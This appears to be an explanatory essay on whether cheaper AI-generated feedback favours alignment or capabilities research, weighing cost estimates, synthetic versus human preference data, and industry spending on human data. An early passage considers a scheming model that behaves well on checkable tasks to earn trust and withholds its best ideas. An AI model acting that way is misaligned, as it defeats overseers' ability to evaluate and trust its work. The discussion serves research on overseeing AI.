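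Alignment researchers have some experimental advantages over biologists or physicists, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and run tests at computer speed. Their experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

Carlsmith proposes experiments for improving people's judgement of harder work, including one in which researchers withhold known answers from a model. They could keep recent string theory results out of its training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Success would show that people can get correct answers from an AI in a subject they can't judge well alone. Philosophy has fewer agreed answers, so researchers could instead plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

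He would also test how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3. Cheap automatic scoring would let them repeat this across many subjects and training methods. The evidence would still be indirect, since a planted error in a philosophy paper may be easier to find than a real flaw in an argument that a new model is safe.

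A model that is scheming, or secretly working to gain power, could also behave well at levels 1 and 2 to earn trust at level 3, and it might withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but thinks the first models capable of such research may not scheme, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble today's. If they do scheme, he would still be more hopeful about getting experimental work from them than conceptual work, because people can check experimental work more thoroughly without trusting the model.

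Better ways of judging difficult work would also help capability teams. A company could use them to train models in business strategy or drug design, and Carlsmith agrees that they are central to capabilities research. He argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers add relatively little, so a meaningful benefit to safety can easily outweigh that contribution. This argument is good for a small group whose methods stay within alignment research, but weaker for a method that works well, because large companies would use it throughout their training.

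Carlsmith doesn't expect automation to remove the need to slow capabilities research. A company could build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher and still fail because it gave the researcher too little computing power or time.

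## The case that the price of feedback is not what limits either

Carlsmith's warning about computing power and time points to a third view, that the price of feedback limits neither capabilities nor alignment work. Besides judgements, a developer needs chips, tasks worth learning from and people who know what to teach. If only judgements get cheaper, the developer soon runs short of something else, and that shortage limits both kinds of work.

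### The price of a task and the price of training on it

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) supports this view with an estimate of how much computing power a developer uses on each task it adds to training. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, published it in August 2025.

They began with the length of an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, a model writes about 20,000 tokens per attempt. Newer training tasks already took about 100,000, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 for the year ahead. They priced these at $15 per million, which is what customers paid for output from the Grok 4 model, because a developer that uses its chips for training can't sell that output. One attempt (a "rollout") then costs $7.50. Training compares many attempts at the same task, and with 64 of them the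 bill for one training run is

500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task

Developers reuse tasks in later experiments and production runs. Five uses bring the total to $2,400.

If a developer pays a supplier $1,000 (a made-up price) for a task and its grader, then spends $2,400 training on it, the total is $3,400. If the supplier's price falls by a factor of 100, to $10, the total falls to $2,410, a saving of about 29 per cent, and the same budget covers 41 per cent more tasks. That gain is useful but far smaller than a hundredfold speed-up, and even a free task would save only $1,000. In general, if feedback makes up a share s of the cost and its price falls k-fold, the total falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/k), which is always less than s.

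The cheap task may also be worse, and if it teaches the model 30 per cent less than the expensive one, the developer loses everything it saved. Erdil and colleagues compare this to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected the price of a task to rise to a few thousand dollars for flagship models within about a year. They also expected full-time experts to spend months on this work, replacing automatic generation and low-paid contractors. Mechanize sells such tasks, and their essay ends by advertising for engineers to build them, so they had a reason to predict high prices.

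The arithmetic is also uncertain, because the essay takes its 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero gives 16. With 16 attempts, five uses of a task cost $600. Cutting the price of a $1,000 task to $10 would lower the total from $1,600 to $610, a saving of 62 per cent.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that computing costs much less, at $0.10 to $1 per attempt at a hard software task. He argued that many training tasks are small and that customers pay perhaps three times what the computing costs. He thought Mechanize had overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more, though he found its figure more believable for a few of the best ones. He expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing power to train with them. At that ratio,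 free environments would reduce combined spending by only 9 per cent.

His reason for the lower estimate is that developers can buy more chips from an established industry, but find it hard to scale up spending on environments quickly and still spend the money well. Environments may therefore take a small share of spending because good ones are scarce, not because developers have all they want. If so, the estimate is weaker evidence that price matters little than it seems, because a method that produced more good environments could help by much more than 9 per cent.

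### Complements and substitutes

How much a price cut helps depends on whether buyers can use more of the cheap input in place of the expensive one. If they can, economists call the inputs substitutes, like butter and margarine. If each is of little use without the other, they are complements, like flour and oven space, and a baker whose oven is full can't bake more bread even if flour is free.

The 29 per cent saving assumes that data and computing power are strict complements, so every task needs the same computing power regardless of prices. A common intermediate assumption is that buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each input, and so buy much more of whichever gets cheaper. The hundredfold price cut would then lower the cost of a given training result by 74 per cent, to 100^(−0.29), or 0.26, of what it was. Erdil and colleagues think data and computing power are complements,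 but they support this with the Ferrari example and don't measure it.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, offer a more formal way to think about it. They model how a buyer should divide a fixed budget between training data and computing power. In their formula, a model's prediction error rises with the sum

a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

Here N is the size of the model, T is the number of examples it trains on, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The other letters are constants. A larger model reduces the first term, and longer training reduces the second. The third represents overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Buying more data reduces only the third term directly.

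In one worked example, the price of data relative to computing power rises 1,000-fold, from that of web text to that of expert labels or simulations. The best share of the budget to spend on data then rises from 12 to 86 per cent. The table reverses the order to show what happens as data gets cheaper.

| Price of data relative to computing | Share of budget spent on data | Distinct examples | Uses of each example | Prediction error |
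|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels or simulations | 86% | 0.86 billion | 1,250 | 2.66 |
| 10 times cheaper | 63% | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 12% | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 |
| Free | 0% | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 |

The first tenfold price cut brings more than two-thirds of the improvement, and the next hundredfold cut brings the rest. After that, even free data makes no visible difference, because the error that more spending could still reduce comes from the size of the model and the length of training.

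Data and computing power behave as complements here, though not strict ones. When data is expensive, the buyer reuses each example more than a thousand times, but reuse is a poor substitute for new examples. A 1,000-fold rise in the price of data cuts the amount bought by a factor of only about 140, so total spending on data rises. It would fall if computing power were a good substitute.

Bryant and Liu chose the constants in the overfitting term for illustration, and their examples are ordinary training data, not judgements of a model's answers, so the table doesn't show how much developers would gain from cheaper feedback today. But it suggests that the gain depends on the starting price, which fits Christiano's account of the years before RLHF better than the claim that price never mattered. At the dollar per judgement that Lambert reports, human graders would cost $10 million for a training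 run that needs ten million judgements, while an answer key would cost very little. The third view is more convincing as a claim about further price cuts in areas where feedback is already cheap.

### When judgement is most of the bill

Some alignment work may still be near the top of that table. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model gives honest medical advice. Each test costs $100, of which $80 pays a doctor to read the answers and $20 pays for computing. If an AI judge replaces the doctor for 80 cents, the test costs $20.80. The team saves 79 per cent and can run 4.8 tests for what one used to cost.

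If a capabilities team pays $1,000 for a task and $2,400 to train on it, the same hundredfold price cut lets it do only 1.4 times as much with its budget. The number of alignment experiments would grow about 3.4 times as much as the number of capabilities experiments. People who think cheap feedback mainly helps alignment would expect this result. Under the third view, then, the effect would be balanced only if feedback makes up a similar share of the cost in both fields.

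The 80 per cent is an assumption, but some alignment work could plausibly reach it. Two 500-token answers cost about 1.5 cents to produce at Grok 4's price, far less than a person charges to choose between them. Longer attempts need more computing power, but they also take longer to read. A 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50 at the same price, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 hours to read it. Judgement therefore makes up nearly all the cost when someone has to read the whole record to know whether an agent behaved well, but almost none of it when a program can check the result.

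The medical example also assumes that the AI judge is as good as the doctor. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models judgement as a channel that can carry only so much information, and derives a minimum error that doesn't depend on the amount of feedback data. Suppose reviewers have two minutes each to judge a 40-page contract. Their marks will mostly reflect whether the opening reads well. Buying a million of these reviews won't reveal a bad clause on page 31 if no reviewer got that far, though giving each reviewer more time or a better tool might.

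### Computing power and the number of researchers

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers. Sixteen of the interviews covered possible limits on automating AI research; computing power came up in 11 of those and data in five. Two participants thought AI could easily produce research ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. That is a shortage of feedback, but cheap labels on chatbot answers wouldn't fix it.

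People disagree about how strictly computing power limits AI research. In one online debate about automated research, a participant estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. Companies still want more of both. If the two were strict complements, the extra chips should have become nearly useless, because there would be too few people to run experiments on them.

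Another participant replied that the number of experiments run at close to the scale of a leading model may matter more than total computing power. That number has barely grown, and may have shrunk, because the leading models have grown so much. If so, a company with unlimited AI researchers could still wait a long time for its experiments.

Alignment research could face the same problem, even if its experiments are often smaller. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* pointed out that Anthropic has said it needs to build frontier models to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will get more expensive as models grow, and cheap judgements will save a smaller share of their total cost.

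### Structural barriers to alignment research

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold back alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which is that the capability of AI systems limits this research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

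The paper is about smarter AI researchers, but its argument also applies to cheaper ones. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 fixes for deceptive behaviour over a weekend. The company still needs an independent reviewer, a rule for how much evidence is enough, and someone with the authority to delay a product if the evidence falls short. If it starts setting this up when the critical period begins, much of that period could pass before it can act on the results. Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* goes further and treats safety as a continuing struggle for institutions, not a technical problem that researchers can solve once.

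In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that alignment research mainly lacks precise questions and good judgement about which to pursue. He expects AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work soon, such as running a set of tests on a new model. It is much harder to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he considers lacked the right precise questions. He expects AI to perhaps double the speed of this kind of work, with no larger change within 18 months, though he calls the quantitative evidence thin.

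If he is right, choosing ideas well becomes more valuable as implementing them gets cheaper. Africa wants funders to stop paying for people to implement ideas and to invest in senior researchers who are good at choosing them. But he also thinks that new ways to check claims about alignment would speed up the hardest work more than anything else. So on his account alignment does lack feedback, but of a kind that no one can buy yet.

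People's reading time may also be a limit. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. They wouldn't need to read everything, but they would depend on AI systems to choose and summarise what they see, and Lermen points out that making such systems trustworthy is itself a goal of alignment research.

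Supporters of automation would answer that researchers' time is the main shortage in work on failures that a benchmark can measure. In Anthropic's experiment on deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 people in all, each with at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on the relevant failure. They accept that researchers at leading companies might have done better, and they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about flawed human judgement applies most strongly to such open-ended research.

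Supporters could also reply that AI can help build institutional capacity, for example by drafting safety assessments and checking whether a company has followed its own rules. That would help institutions that lack staff, but it would do less where the people in charge disagree about how much risk to accept or don't want to delay a product.

Even if the position paper is right about alignment, cheap feedback could affect the balance between the two fields. AI companies already have teams, budgets and release schedules for making models more capable. If structural barriers hold back alignment alone, cheaper feedback will speed up capabilities but not alignment, as people who hold the first view fear.

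## How far the price of a judgement has fallen, and what the money buys

All three views depend on how useful a cheap judgement is for training a model. Lee and colleagues found human and AI feedback about equally good for summaries, but they compared equal numbers of examples. A developer with a fixed budget can buy far more judgements from a model than from people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the two at equal cost.

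### The same money, spent two ways

They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. Their strongest human data on helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset whose annotators compared chatbot answers using written guidelines. For summaries, they used comparisons that OpenAI had collected.

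To make the synthetic data, a small model adopted random personas, invented conversations or posts, and wrote two candidate responses to each. A larger model compared each pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. The models being trained first learned to imitate the preferred responses. They were then trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

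A human preference pair cost an estimated $1.30. A synthetic one cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, including the cost of writing the text. For helpfulness, $400 buys 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1.

Quality was measured by win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. The same money spent on human data bought too few examples to make much difference. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs, and even then it beat the best synthetic result only for Llama and Qwen. Banerjee and colleagues tested no budgets between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so human data may catch up well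 before the higher figure.

On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72 per cent for its best synthetic result. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. It won 41 per cent of comparisons before any training, 20 per cent after training on $300 of human pairs, and 42 per cent after $7,800. At $15,600 it reached 53 per cent, still less than synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

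The difference in price makes it awkward to combine the two sources. Splitting $13,000 evenly would buy 5,000 human pairs and about 637,000 synthetic ones, so people would supply less than 1 per cent of the data. Even if 95 per cent of the money went to people, synthetic pairs would outnumber human ones by nearly seven to one. The two totals would be close only if people got 99 per cent. That split would buy 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

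Banerjee and colleagues tried splits between 95 and 99 per cent, and in nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, Llama's mixtures scored between 52 and 56 per cent, below both the all-human and the all-synthetic results. These results are evidence against mixing the two kinds of data in bulk, but they don't rule out that a small number of carefully chosen human judgements would help.

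### The ceiling on synthetic data

Judging accounted for nearly all the cost of the synthetic data. Of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness set, about $1,053 paid for the 32 votes on each pair. On average, 92 per cent of the votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about 92 per cent of the time. A single vote would have cost roughly a twentieth of a cent per pair, and people would have cost nearly 3,000 times as much. But the models had already gained most of what they could from a few hundred dollars of data, so cutting the price further would have achieved little.

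Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limits how much the models can improve. One small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so the models probably learned less from each additional example. Training on more examples could also make a model worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 per cent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

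This fits the view that price matters little once feedback is cheap. Using a stronger model to write or judge the examples might make better results possible, though it would probably cost more per pair.

Human data also has quality problems. One of the datasets, from Stanford, infers preferences from Reddit votes. It counts a comment as better than another on the same post if it appeared later but scored higher. Training on this dataset made all three models worse, and keeping only serious question-and-answer forums and large differences in score didn't fix the problem. Reddit users also reward jokes and whatever they see first, so their votes are a poor guide to which answer helps.

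### How far to trust the comparison

The final judge in this experiment was a model, and it may favour the same kinds of response as the model that labelled the synthetic data. To check the judge, two of the researchers each judged the same 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 per cent. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time and with the judge 78 and 66 per cent. The judge therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but on summaries that is a low standard.

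The judge's instructions may also have favoured synthetic data on summaries, because the judge had to fail any summary that repeated itself or ran longer than the post. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Some of synthetic data's advantage may therefore reflect brevity, which a developer could probably teach in other ways.

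The $1.30 is also an estimate. It comes from a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots, and it covers only the workers' pay. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 lead to the same conclusions. Having people judge 10,000 pairs would cost $400 only if they were paid 4 cents a pair.

A more serious limit is that the models in the experiment are small. Companies train much larger models and use much better ones to write and judge the data, and either difference could change where the gains from synthetic data level off. The experiment also compares whole datasets, which differ in their prompts and answers as well as in who judged them. It is good evidence about what a small laboratory should buy, but weaker evidence about how a person's judgement compares with a model's on the same pair of answers.

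### Prices for other kinds of judgement

Other comparisons put the price gap anywhere from almost nothing to more than 500-fold. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for marking which features of something a text praises or criticises, with three people labelling each example. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, compared the cost of whole test sets, which developers use to check whether training has worked.

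| What the money buys | People | Model | People cost how many times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two helpful answers | $1.30 | $0.0102 | about 130 |
| Choice between two summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | about 67 |
| Label on a TikTok comment | $0.083 | about $0.001 | about 80 |
| Sentiment labels, open model | about $0.55 | at most $0.0025 | at least 220 |
| Sentiment labels, GPT-5.2 Pro | about $0.55 | about $0.36 | about 1.5 |
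| Test set covering more than 40 occupations | over $500,000 | under $1,000 | over 500 |

The two sentiment rows show how much the gap depends on the choice of judge. A developer who needs the most expensive model to get reliable labels may save very little.

Hakimi and colleagues also tested the cheap labels by training small classifiers on them and scoring the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled. With 3,800 training labels from each source, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as the crowdworkers' or slightly better. The human labels cost $316. For $28, GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool of nearly 26,000 comments, and this larger set produced better classifiers than the human labels did for three of the four language models used as starting points. For one of those three, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.771,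 compared with 0.726 for human labels. For the fourth model, human labels did better, scoring 0.740 to GPT-5.2's 0.718.

To get good labels, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. When they asked one broad question instead, the model tended to flag any comment that combined words about immigration with a negative tone. They had split the question because crowdworkers in a pilot disagreed widely over a single broad one.

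The cheap labels also led to a different kind of error. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90 per cent confident in 2 to 14 per cent of their mistakes, compared with 11 to 30 per cent for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to its moderators would catch fewer of the mistakes made by the GPT-trained classifiers. Every version of the AI judge, including one built on a different model, also flagged more comments about border control than people did, by at least 45 percentage points. This hardly affected the overall scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed it.

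The 500-fold gap for test sets is less certain. Wan and colleagues used models to write at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations, and compared the cost with that of GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. They estimated GDPval's cost at $566,296, assuming 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, at each occupation's average wage. They have only low to medium confidence in this figure. The 109 minutes is how long people took to review a model's answer, which is a different job from reviewing a new task, and the estimate leaves out the time spent writing the tasks.

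Wan and colleagues consider GDPval the better of the two test sets, because its tasks call for finished work, such as a legal brief, and test abilities such as using tools. Scores on the two sets had an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models. The cheap set is therefore useful for telling strong models from weak ones, but less reliable for choosing between two similar models.

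### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judge gets most cases right, people can concentrate on the ones it gets wrong. But those are hard to find without having people check everything.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find AI labels that are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first labels which answer in each pair is better, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the patterns that hold across most of the data, so a label that doesn't fit them is more likely to be wrong. Suppose GPT-4o preferred answer A to answer B. If the reward model scores A far above B, the method keeps the label. If it scores them about equally, or B somewhat higher, the pair is a candidate for human review. If it scores B far higher, the method reverses the label without human review. The researchers then train a new reward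 model on the human labels, which they count several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. They repeat this process for several rounds.

On a set of conversations from Anthropic, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7 per cent of the time. After people labelled 6 per cent of the pairs, the reward model was 89.6 per cent accurate. On summaries, labelling 7 per cent of the pairs by hand raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Without human labels, five rounds of the method improved accuracy on the conversations by less than one percentage point, so the gain depended on new information from people.

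Xu and colleagues then used the labels to train chatbots. On the Anthropic conversations, the resulting model beat its starting point in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, against 55.7 per cent for a model trained entirely on human labels and 49.2 per cent for one trained entirely on AI labels. The researchers think their method beat the all-human labels because it also filters out noisy examples. The judge was again a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

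At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, having people label 100,000 pairs would cost $130,000. Buying a synthetic pair for every case and human labels for 6 per cent of them would cost $1,020 plus $7,800, or 93 per cent less. Human labels would then make up 88 per cent of the bill, so even free AI labels would reduce it by only about an eighth. The human share of the bill could be larger, because the hard cases sent to people probably take longer than average to label.

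*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for deciding in advance which kinds of cases should go to people. The researchers collected more than 10,000 pairs with labels from both people and GPT-4, then trained a simple statistical model to predict how good a reward model would be if people labelled some kinds of pairs and GPT-4 labelled the others. This let them compare many possible divisions of the work without training a reward model for each. The best division, in which people labelled about 37 per cent of the pairs, beat having people label them all.

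The hybrid method saves 63 per cent of the human labels, compared with 93 or 94 per cent for Xu and colleagues' method, but the two used different data and measures of success. The hybrid method's result also relies on scores from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that once models score about 80 on RewardBench, further gains don't reliably carry over to other tests.

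Miranda found that the prompts that benefited from human judgement tended to be moderately complex or to raise moderate safety concerns. Simple prompts may not need a person, and the most complex may be as hard for people as for models. If this pattern holds more widely, safety data will get cheaper more slowly than data about routine requests, because more of it will still need human judgement. But the evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one dataset with GPT-4 as the judge, and Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmlessness.

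Routing is also useful outside AI training. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online retail that chooses between a quick answer from a model, a slower reasoned one and human review. The company sets the budget for human review, and the cases that people label can help improve the prompts and training data.

### What people still add

Cheap judgements replace human ones best when someone has already worked out what a good answer looks like and can check a sample of the results. Lambert describes a similar division of labour across post-training. Models now write better example answers at scale than most people can, and they score outputs cheaply, but people still have to create the benchmarks and correct labels that the scores depend on.

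Liu and colleagues measured what different kinds of human effort contribute to a reward model that initially averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Adding preference data filtered by models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and adding data filtered by people raised it by 2.3.

Annotators added much more when they had more to work with. In a separate test, those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, those who also had guidance written for each case added 1.1, and those who could also search the web, have code run and consult AI assistants added 3.2. Models can most easily replace people's quick choices between two answers. Careful checking is worth more and probably costs well over $1.30. Today's model judges are better than those Liu and colleagues used, so they may have closed some of this gap.

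A small amount of careful human work can also improve a large number of AI judgements. When Liu and colleagues showed their AI judges similar cases that people had already labelled, the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than one built with AI judges alone. They used this method to help build a training set of 26 million pairs, most of which no person needed to check.

People can also discover that the question is flawed. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one specific person, or an unspecified person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for the majority vote of the human annotators. But when people disagreed, their reasons exposed inconsistencies in the categories. A researcher using only the model would have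 had more accurate labels but less reason to question the categories.

Even when AI labels are good enough to train on, a developer needs other evidence to know it. Hakimi and colleagues had several people label each of 1,200 comments and had an expert check a tenth of them. Those human labels cost more than everything GPT-5.2 produced, but without them the researchers couldn't have known that the $28 training set was usually better than the $316 one.

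## Whether developers now spend less on people, and who gets the money

Some judgements that used to cost $1.30 now cost a cent when a model makes them, so developers ought to be spending less on people. OpenAI once forecast that its spending on training data would fall from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast probably dates from 2024, because it came with a revenue estimate of $4 billion, close to what OpenAI earned that year.

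Spending across the industry seems to have grown instead. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest sellers of human training data, above $1.4 billion. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026), a Chinese account of the industry, cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for its rival Surge AI. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a third company, Mercor, was selling at a rate of $2 billion a year in June 2026. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge was still selling close to $1 billion a year. If so, Mercor and Surge together would be selling more than Scale and Surge did in 2024, even without Scale's remaining business or the more than 35 start-ups that build RL environments.

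Mercor's rise alone would overstate the growth in developers' spending on people. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for $14.3 billion, and other developers reportedly took their business elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that this shift partly explains why Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September.

Vendors' sales also leave out what developers spend on people they hire directly. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it started. Hiring directly lets a developer avoid paying a vendor's margin and can keep its training plans secret. If vendors' sales fall, it may only be because developers have hired the same people themselves.

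### Human work against computing

Two estimates of how this spending compares with the cost of computing seem to contradict each other. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that the main labelling companies' combined 2024 revenue was 3.1 times the cost of the computing that went into six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They concluded that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continues.

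The revenue and computing cost in that ratio differ in scope. The revenue includes everything the vendors sold in a year, whatever customers used it for. The computing cost, according to Zhu and Kang's notes, covers only each model's final training run and excludes earlier research. If final runs made up a tenth of all computing, including research, counting the rest would lower the ratio from 3.1 to 0.31.

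In one of Zhu and Kang's examples, the Chinese developer MiniMax used about $500,000 of computing for the final training run of its M1 model. They estimate that human labels for its 140,000 training examples would have cost $14 million, at $100 each, or 28 times as much. But a final run can be a small part of what a developer spends on computing. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly 300 times the cost of that run. The $14 million is also only an estimate of what people would have charged, and nobody has shown that MiniMax paid it.

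Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The industry's total labelling costs can't have grown that much. They cite Scale's 2024 revenue as about $870 million (well below Kourabi and Patel's figure), and even if all vendors together sold $2 billion that year, 88-fold growth would mean they had sold only $23 million the year before. They say that Mercor, which was tiny in 2023, accounts for most of the growth, so the 88-fold figure may be an average of separate companies' growth rates.

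Company accounts give a better test because they show the most a developer could have spent on data. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers.

| Developer and period | Research computing | Staff and everything else except computing | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million | 0.71 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $134 million | 0.94 |
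| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $120 million | 0.66 |

Even if all the salaries, office leases and advertising in the third column had been payments for human data, data would still have cost less than research computing at all three companies. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its own projections late in the year, so they are less certain than the other two, which come from stock market filings. They also describe 2025, not 2024. But if the ratio was truly 3.1, it would have had to drop sharply within a year to fit under these limits.

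Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026 suggest the same thing. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, and compare it with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026. This comparison makes their case look stronger because OpenAI is the bigger company. $1 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic itself spent on research computing in 2025, though its computing has grown quickly since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments in the company's prospectus at roughly $800 billion.

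The share looks smaller for OpenAI. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts the company's 2024 research and development spending at $7.81 billion, based on audited accounts. If the $500 million forecast for data was roughly right for that year, data made up about 6 per cent of the total. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since raised its planned spending on model training to $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Its data spending would have to exceed $3 billion in 2026 to reach a tenth of that year's figure.

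The largest developers probably spend between a few per cent and 25 per cent as much on human data as on research computing. This supports the third view's claim that a further fall in the price of feedback would save them little. It also means they can afford to pay more for feedback if better feedback makes their computing more productive.

### Why cheap grading creates paid work

Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour takes five hours to write a contract-review task and a rubric for grading it. A developer runs the task 320 times over several training runs. If the lawyer also graded each attempt, at 15 minutes apiece, the grading would take 80 hours and cost $32,000. An AI judge that follows the lawyer's rubric might do it for 10 cents an attempt, or $32 in total. Including the $2,000 for writing the task and rubric, the cost per graded attempt would fall from about $106 to a little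 over $6.

Cheap grading can raise spending on people, as these made-up numbers illustrate. At $106 an attempt, a developer might never train on legal work. At $6, it might order a thousand legal tasks and pay lawyers $2 million to write them. The lawyers would gain that writing work and lose only grading that they probably would never have been asked to do at $106 an attempt.

Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor's experts now write tasks and the checks that decide whether an agent has completed them. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software for agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained the purchase by arguing that a model can now learn almost any task that people can define and score, so places to practise are scarce. Foody has a commercial interest in this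 claim, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described the supply of good tasks as the constraint.

Several interviewees put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee had seen prices of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Many contracts run to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work, including whether they had a chatbot do it.

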